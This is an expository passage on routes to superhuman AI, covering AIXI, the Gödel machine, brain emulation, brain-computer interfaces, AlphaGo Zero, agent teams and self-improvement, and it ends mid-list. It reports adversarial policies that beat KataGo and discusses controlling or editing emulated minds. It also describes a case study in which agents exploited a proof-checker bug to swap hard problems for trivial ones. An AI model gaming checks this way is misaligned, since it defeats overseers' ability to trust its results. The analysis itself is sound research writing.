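Some approximations to AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues write that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell an engineer how to build an engine.

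They also see a possible link with current practice. A language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, which amounts to compressing it, and this can be regarded as a limited version of AIXI's first three steps. Developers would then add planning. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and the models' success owes little to the theory. No one could calculate the resulting system's exact score, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit.

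Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, sets limits on any machine that has to finish in a reasonable time. Every known method that always finds the shortest delivery route through a list of towns takes time that grows very rapidly as towns are added, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. A superintelligence would face the same growth. If the time doubles with each extra town, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more towns in the same time.

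Most such limits concern finding exact answers in the worst case, so they matter less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well and take far less computation. For example, a delivery firm can plan its deliveries with a fast method from the 1970s that, for ordinary distances, never gives a route more than 50% longer than the shortest. To surpass people, a machine only has to find better routes than they do, and people can't solve the worst cases either. The limits matter more when an approximate answer is useless, as with an encryption key that is almost right.

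Some of the limits are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If one held up, some problems would be easier than most computer scientists have assumed.

### The Gödel machine

AIXI has a fixed method and unlimited computing power. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different ideal, the Gödel machine, which has limited hardware and can rewrite any part of its program. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its code, its assumptions about the world, and the quantity it should maximise.

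The proof searcher goes through possible proofs one after another, looking for one that shows that switching to a new program now would bring more expected benefit than leaving the current one running. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. Leaving the current program running includes the option of searching longer for a better change, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. The new program can also replace the proof searcher, so the machine could improve the way it improves itself.

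Requiring proof protects the machine from changes that merely look good, but only if its axioms are true. If an axiom about the world is false, the machine can make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof. Requiring proof also rules out many good changes. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that certain rewrites are useful.

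The practical difficulty is greater, because engineers who change how a neural network learns can rarely prove that the change will help. They try it and measure the results. A Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites its code, and it might search for longer than anyone could wait without finding one. Schmidhuber's guarantee would still hold, because it covers only the rewrites the machine makes.

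### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI, or about one in which an accident alters its reasoning. Any real machine is part of the world it reasons about and often has to deal with other machines that are trying to predict it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. Its agent forms hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet when several agents model one another, because each agent's model must contain the other agents' models, which contain it in turn. Meulemans and colleagues meet it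 with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

The preference for simplicity can lead an embedded agent to cooperate. A universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of dissimilar agents, because part of the description serves for all of them. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it, and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, both should defect. The embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

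This partly answers Danaher's doubt about whether self-interested copies of a machine would cooperate. However, Meulemans and colleagues prove only that their agents settle on policies that are close to the best according to the agents' own beliefs, which may misjudge how alike the agents are. The extension makes the ideal more coherent but no easier to build, because it needs a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer can provide.

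### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Universal intelligence is a single number because Legg and Hutter defined it as a weighted sum. Any set of scores can be added up this way, so the formula is not evidence that a single ability produces them all. Psychologists have argued about whether people have such an ability. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Other psychologists divide intelligence into separate abilities, and many now combine the two views in a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

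People who do well on IQ tests tend to do well at other mental tasks, but this correlation need not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a program could get a respectable IQ score using special-purpose routines for shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, instead scores systems on ten qualities, including planning, memory and generality. He combines the scores with a geometric mean, so one very low score sharply reduces the total. With equal weights, agent A from the earlier example would score 0.73 and agent B 0.28, because B scored 0.1 on one task. Chojecki tried the scale only on synthetic data, so the paper proposes a measure but reports no findings about real systems. The scale still shows that even a composite score depends on how much a strength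 should make up for a weakness, which can't be settled by measurement.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. If one program reaches a certain standard at chess after a hundred games and another needs a hundred million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that both began with equally little knowledge of the game.

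Universal intelligence captures part of this, since an agent that learns quickly starts collecting rewards sooner, but it doesn't discount knowledge that the designers put in. A machine with a vast stock of prepared answers could outscore every person on Legg and Hutter's measure and still need far more practice than a child to learn a new game. Measuring performance is more useful for judging what a machine can do now, while Chollet's measure is a better guide to how it will cope with a problem that nobody prepared it for.

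## Designs that copy or extend the human brain

Engineers might build a machine as capable as a person without understanding how intelligence works, by copying a human brain. In whole brain emulation, they would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build software that behaves as that brain would. Engineers could also try to improve a living brain by connecting it to a computer or changing its biology.

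### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the plan that most later work follows. It has three stages.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images have to show details about a tenth of that size. With present methods, the process destroys the brain.
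2. **Interpretation.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how each part behaves. The map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome.
3. **Simulation.** A computer works out, moment by moment, how every part responds to its neighbours. It also has to simulate a body and some surroundings, because a brain needs something to sense and to move.

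The plan is attractive because it needs so little theory. A programmer would have to know how a neuron responds to its inputs, but not how billions of neurons together come up with a joke.

Whole brain emulation needs a level of detail below which the brain's workings stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have such a level. A program that imitates an old games console only has to reproduce the console's bits, not its electric currents. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny eddies change the large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, whole brain emulation won't work. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might try it.

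| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions, or brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons, when they fire, and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron |
| 6 | Also the chemicals that cells use for energy and signalling |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity and the layout inside each cell |
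| 10–11 | Single molecules, or their quantum interactions |

Levels further down the table require less understanding but far more data and computing power. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were guesses by a small group of interested people, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

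### From worm to mouse

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough account of progress. It calls a model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

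The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm. BAAIWorm, a leading model from 2024, includes 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it crawls toward a chemical in a realistic zigzag. But its builders adjusted the synapses until the activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the match doesn't show that they found the worm's real settings. The wiring diagram alone doesn't supply those settings. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because some of them spread chemically outside the synapses. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, the small molecules that carry much of this chemical signalling.

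The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete adult connectome. A map published in 2024 covers a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and a 2025 map covers a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the status report, led a team that turned the female map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They tuned only one number, the strength shared by all the synapses, using the circuit that makes a fly extend its feeding tube when it tastes sugar. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

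That result is impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, and it is the best evidence so far that researchers can learn a good deal from wiring alone. But it is narrower than "a simulation of a whole fly brain" suggests. The tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model has no body. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. Other virtual flies do have bodies, and one walks and flies much like a real fly, but it is controlled by an artificial neural network trained for the purpose rather than by a fly's connectome.

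The MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, covering about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or 0.2% of the brain. The team had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, and it is very rare to have both structure and activity from the same animal. Software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the nerve fibres. A human sample of the same size is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

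A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Proofreaders of the fly map spent an average of 19 minutes on each neuron. At that rate a human brain would take about 14 million working years, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The uncompressed images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. The cost of mapping a neuron is falling quickly, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030, at which point mapping every neuron in a human brain would still cost about $86 billion.

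Money and better software may solve the mapping problem, but measuring activity is harder. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect each time a neuron fires, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt anyone will do so in a mammal for the foreseeable future. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably, even in the worm.

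The "human-scale" simulations in headlines have had nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and no human connectome, so they showed only that computers can handle a model of that size. The Blue Brain Project built a far more detailed model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, but it inferred the wiring from which branches came close to each other. Some of the model's activity resembled a living rat's, but this is weak evidence that the model is accurate, since quite different settings can produce the same activity.

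In the Allen Institute article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) says that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human emulation might come "in our lifetime". The first forecast seems plausible for a worm or a fly, depending on how strict the test is. The second depends on solving a problem that remains unsolved even for the smallest brains.

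### How a copy could surpass its original

A perfect emulation would start out as clever as the person scanned, but it could outperform that person if its owners ran it faster or copied it. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in 3.65 days, but a one-day laboratory test would feel like more than three months of waiting.

Running an emulation faster would take more hardware. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, argues that doubling an emulation's speed would at first cost about twice as much (reported in Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). If so, a computer that can run one emulation at 100 times human speed could instead run 100 copies at human speed and do the same total amount of thinking, provided the copies could divide the work.

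Emulating a brain could take a lot of computing power. Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that running one emulation at normal speed would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second. Even the low end of that range is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure for matching what the brain can do, because an emulation also has to reproduce biological detail that a program designed from scratch could leave out.

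Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes how copying could improve the workforce as well as enlarge it. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he imagines a digital person who makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, keeps the most successful and copies that one many times. Hanson argues that employers could copy whichever worker accepted the lowest wage until they had enough workers. Wages would then fall toward the cost of running the hardware, which might be less than a biological person needs to live on.

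All this gives more thinking of a human kind. A thousand copies of an ordinary physicist would share the same gaps and habits, and might all miss the same idea. To improve the quality of its thinking, an emulation would have to change its own brain. The plan is convenient because it lets people copy a brain without understanding it, but those people would not know what to alter. Sotala suggests making thousands of copies, changing each one slightly, testing them for a long time and deleting those that get worse. That might work, but it treats each failed copy as disposable, and the copies would presumably object.

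### Joining people to machines

Brain-computer interfaces let a person control a computer, or receive signals from one, directly through the nervous system. The best current implants read the activity of a few hundred neurons or fewer in the brain areas that control movement, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University, in *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, with about one word in four wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues, in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), decoded 97.5% of another patient's words correctly, at about 32 words a minute. Both rates are well below that of ordinary speech, around 150 words a minute.

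These results are life-changing for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but they don't yet make anyone faster than a healthy person. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, said in 2024 that its first user had moved a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI by merging with it. Zheng and Meister's measurements cast doubt on the assumption behind this, that people are held back by how fast they can type and speak. The researchers predicted that even with an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

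Besides carrying messages, an implant might do some of the brain's work. Sotala mentions research on artificial replacements for parts of the brain, and a proposal for "exocortices", implants that would gradually take over the work of the cortex. A person with one might think better, but the living part of the brain would stay as slow as before, even if engineers kept improving the implant. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a task still had to go through the living brain, the person and implant together could never finish it more than ten times faster than the person alone, a limit that wouldn't apply to a machine working without a person.

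The user could avoid this limit by letting the implant make more of the decisions. The pair would then keep pace, but the person would contribute less and less to its actions. Merging could therefore help people use machines somewhat more capable than themselves, but I see little evidence that it could do more.

Changing biology is slower still. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by at most about 11.5 points, if a genetic test could perfectly predict the differences between embryos. The standard deviation among sibling embryos is about 7.5 points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the tests then available would give a gain of about 2.5 points. The children would also need twenty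 years or more to grow up. Several generations of selection might produce people well outside today's range, but by then AI developers would have had a century to improve their machines.

### Whether human origin makes these minds safer

Some people hope for emulations because they would already have human motives, which people understand far better than the aims of an unfamiliar program. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the hope that emulations could "scale trusted human cognition" while others develop superintelligence. A thousand copies of a careful safety researcher, running at 100 times human speed, would do about 270 years of thinking every day.

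The hope depends on a very accurate copy. An emulation that behaved like a human being in general would meet one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success, but nobody would have a particular reason to trust it. People who trusted the original person would have reason to trust the emulation only if it kept that person's character, including in situations the original never faced. A small error in modelling the brain's chemistry might leave memory and speech intact while changing temper or judgement.

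Even a perfect copy of a human brain would be in a position no human has ever been in. It would have human motives such as ambition, resentment and fear of death, which societies restrain with laws and rivals of roughly equal strength. Those restraints would no longer work on an emulation that thinks 100 times faster than the police. People who gained absolute power have often abused it, although those who seek it may be worse than average to begin with.

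Sotala describes two ways to rid an emulation of tiredness and boredom. Its operators could delete it when it tires and restart it from a copy made while it was fresh, or they could edit its brain so that it never tires. Either would make it a better worker. But boredom also leads people to question what they are doing, and someone who can remove it can presumably change loyalty or conscience too, once they know which parts of the brain to edit.

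Selection could change the motives of emulated workers without anyone editing their brains. Suppose one worker in a hundred never objects to an order, and employers copy that kind twice as often as the rest in each round of hiring. After seven rounds, obedient workers are in the majority. A company could run seven rounds in a week, while a comparable shift through human evolution needs many generations. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to have a similar effect, with owners frequently erasing "obsolete" minds and replacing them with more profitable ones.

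Emulations would be easier to control than people in one respect, because whoever runs the computer could pause them, inspect them or restore an earlier version. Karnofsky warns that a ruler could program a virtual society to reset itself whenever someone else was about to take power. The operator would have nearly complete control over the emulations, and everyone else would have to rely on the operator's good intentions.

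Research toward emulation could also produce a less human kind of AI before it produces an emulated person. Sandberg and Bostrom list better AI among the likely uses of partial results. A developer who discovered how the cortex learns could build that method into a machine without copying anyone's memories, affections or conscience, and would probably finish long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain.

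## Experiments on learning, search and groups of agents

Machines have already surpassed people at some demanding tasks without anyone copying a brain. Board games are the clearest case because the rules are exact, nobody disputes who won, and researchers can remove one part of a program and measure how much worse it plays.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and learned by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*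 (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop that can be summarized in five steps.

1. A neural network looks at the position, gives every legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out continuations. At each turn it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is how well the move has turned out on average so far. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
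3. After 1,600 continuations, the program picks a move, with a preference for those the search tried most often.
4. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move toward the search's choices and its forecasts move toward the actual results. The next games use the improved network.

The fifth step reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the network's forecast, *z* is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and the sum covers every move, with *p* as the network's probability and π as the search's. If the network gives a move 10% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the network's figure toward 60%. The network can then propose without a search a move that it previously needed one to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. Looking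 ahead usually finds stronger moves than the network's first guess, so the search keeps providing better moves for the network to learn from. Training on the true result of each game also keeps the loop from merely reinforcing the network's mistakes.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on experts' moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Human examples help a learner improve quickly at first, but they may also keep it near the level of the people who supplied them.

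AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it understood "ladders" only late in training, though people learn this capturing pattern almost at once. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Chollet's definition is based on learning from little experience, so by that measure AlphaGo Zero is much less impressive than its results suggest.

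### Practising in advance and thinking at the time

Silver and colleagues also measured how much of the program's strength came from looking ahead during a game. They trained a larger network for 40 days and rated the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, it reached 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144) and well below the one that beat Lee (3,739). Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means odds of more than 100,000 to one in favor of the version that searched. The gap still understates what search contributed, because the network had learned from the results of searching.

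Raw computing power doesn't explain this. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every serious domain, including chess, even with more computing power. The network makes the search useful by identifying the few moves worth considering.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones found that a program with less training could make up for it by searching longer during play, and that the trade-off followed a simple rule. In the data that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses, the search always covered 64 positions during training and varied only during play, so differences in strength between those runs came entirely from search during play.

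Jones had not expected training and search during a game to substitute for each other so easily, because search seemed to take much less computation. He settled on the explanation that training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise, while a search only has to deal with the one on the board.

More computation brought steady but diminishing gains. According to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a program's Elo rating rose with the logarithm of its training computation, at the same rate on every size of board. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of points but takes twice as much extra computation as the one before. To explain this, Jones suggested a simple model in which each player draws on a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and whoever picks the better strategy wins. In that model, a player with twice its rival's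 computation would win two games in three. Jones saw no sudden jumps in ability, though he warned that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Other researchers have since found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also simple games.

The "reasoning" models of 2025 and 2026 also combine reinforcement learning with extra computation at answer time. A language model first learns to predict human text. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, often on artificial tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the original text training, or more. When someone asks a question, the model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several attempts and search among them. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's five seconds of search, although most models do not explore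 a tree of moves. Developers can also train the next model on answers that the current one improved by thinking for longer, and the next model could then improve answers for its successor in the same way.

The loop is harder to run outside games. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, so something has to separate good answers from bad ones. The rules of Go do this automatically, and a program that checks proofs or runs tests can do it for some of mathematics and programming. No comparable check exists for whether a business plan is sound. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. Nobody yet knows how to build a fast and broad measure of quality for work that people can no longer judge.

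### Whether machines can form new concepts

A machine might think faster than people and remember more, yet still have only ideas that people thought of first. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Today's models learned concepts such as force from people who had spent centuries extracting them from the physical world.

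The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, and rests on an argument about consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that physical processes contain no symbols of their own. A circuit's voltage varies continuously, and it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because somebody chose to divide it that way. On his account, only an agent that has experiences can do this. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop (2026) replies that earlier critics of AI had anticipated these claims, but defends the central point against philosophers who locate computation in physical mechanisms.

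Machines may be able to discover useful concepts even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, because a program can find a better plan whether or not it experiences anything. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's internal activity, so AlphaZero had formed those concepts, or something very close to them, on its own.

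Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a list of weights, one for each artificial neuron. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Then they calculated the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

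Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Examples of it had to help another AI program learn to play similar positions, which examples of random directions did not do. The concept also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human grandmasters. In one resulting puzzle, most chess players would attack the exposed black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This slow plan seems to let Black recover, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage.

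Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve such puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and took another test, and all four improved. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had only four players, and it compared each player's scores before and after studying the solutions, so practice may account for some of the gain. The method could also miss ideas that AlphaZero uses but other learners can't pick up from examples, so the result doesn't show that people could understand everything a superhuman machine has learned.

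The new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that break the usual human principles of play. AlphaZero had no human concepts to recombine, so defenders of the abstraction barrier can't dismiss this as only recombination. They could better argue that people had already done the hardest part by giving AlphaZero a board, distinct pieces, legal moves and an exact definition of winning, whereas scientists have to work out for themselves what the "pieces" are.

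AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that a machine can go beyond human concepts, but only weak evidence that a model trained mostly on human text could readily do so in an unfamiliar science. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them, has found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). As with AlphaZero, though, people chose the problem and how to score the results.

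Genewein and colleagues suggest that models may need to learn by interacting with the physical world, in which case their progress would depend partly on how fast experiments can be run. They also think the barrier might keep individual systems near human level while large groups of them still became superintelligent.

### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

KataGo is a Go program that learned largely by self-play and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker doesn't play Go well, but it lures KataGo into serious blunders. Most famously, it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't notice the danger until too late. Human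 experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. It also worked against programs that the attacker had never trained against.

An ordinary club player would see that the ring was in danger. KataGo probably misses the danger because it learned mainly from games against itself, in which neither side played in this odd way.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same attack. Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change and the defenders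 knew roughly what to expect.

An average score can therefore hide serious failures. A machine could outperform people on nearly every task in a test and still fail badly when someone looks for its weak points, or when circumstances happen to resemble an attack. Such weaknesses might also help people stop a hostile machine. But Wang and colleagues could take their time training their attacker against KataGo, and people might not get that chance with a machine that was trying to prevent it.

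### A superintelligence made of many parts

Bostrom's collective superintelligence could consist entirely of AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that developers build many AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a design. Some services would develop new services. Together they could do everything a single superintelligent agent could, but none would need broad goals of its own. People could keep control by deciding which services to connect and what each may do. But customers often want one system to do a whole job, and companies that meet this demand would rebuild the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

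Human organisations outperform individuals partly because people work in parallel and specialise. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to hunt and farm to survive, even with every textbook available. It is less clear whether AI systems gain as much from specialising. Today's "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, so their gains tend to come from parallel work. Nobody knows whether a group of near-identical models can produce the mix of ideas that a varied group of people does.

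However, machines might coordinate better than people. A human company needs layers of managers because one director can't talk to ten thousand employees, but an AI director could.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have begun to test when a team of AI agents does better than one. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. On questions that need a single answer, more agents usually help, because they can outvote one that makes a mistake. On longer tasks, each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake can spread.

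*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a single agent could work for longer than each member of a team. In the simplest kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In others, a lead agent assigned and checked the work, the agents debated, or both. The table shows results for five of the six sets of tasks, with the teams' scores given as changes relative to the single agent's score.

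| Task | One agent's average score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can look through company filings and news at the same time, whereas the Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Amdahl's law suggests that extra agents would help little on a task like this, but the teams did much worse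 than a single agent because messages used up a budget that the agents needed for reasoning.

Checking made a large difference. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra computation caused by coordination failures as a factor of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that the separate agents were wrong 17 times as often.

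Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, though the office work shows this is not a strict rule. As models improve, one agent will pass that level on more of today's tasks. This is weak evidence against a collective superintelligence, because one would matter most for problems that no single agent can solve. The more serious limitation is that a team needs a problem that can be divided into parts.

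The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. Two of the six task sets used only 20 problems each, and the strongest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The equal budgets also make the comparison stricter than practice requires, since a company with spare computing power may be willing to pay ten times as much for a slightly better or faster answer.

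Adding more agents can also make a system less efficient. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both the amount per agent and the total rose. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. The figure of eight measures the text processed under one way of organising the work, not the quality of the result, so it is not a general limit. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes judging each expansion as an economist would judge a growing firm, by whether the next agent adds more than it costs to run and maintain.

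Bad behaviour can also spread through a group as quickly as good ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that allowed agents to replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. The researchers thought being able to do either would have been enough to contain the cheating.

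## Models of self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, but people designed its network architecture, search and training method, and these stayed fixed as it learned. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so the design improves too. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI systems could write better code and designs for their successors, produce data for later systems to learn from, or work in groups that divide up tasks so efficiently that they free resources for further growth.

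A weak version of the self-improvement loop already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. A 1% gain will not set off a runaway process. Several economists have tried to work out how large the gains would have to be for each round of improvement to make the next one faster.

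### Good's missing premise

I. J. Good expected the loop to end in an "intelligence explosion". His argument has five steps.

1. Somebody will build a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
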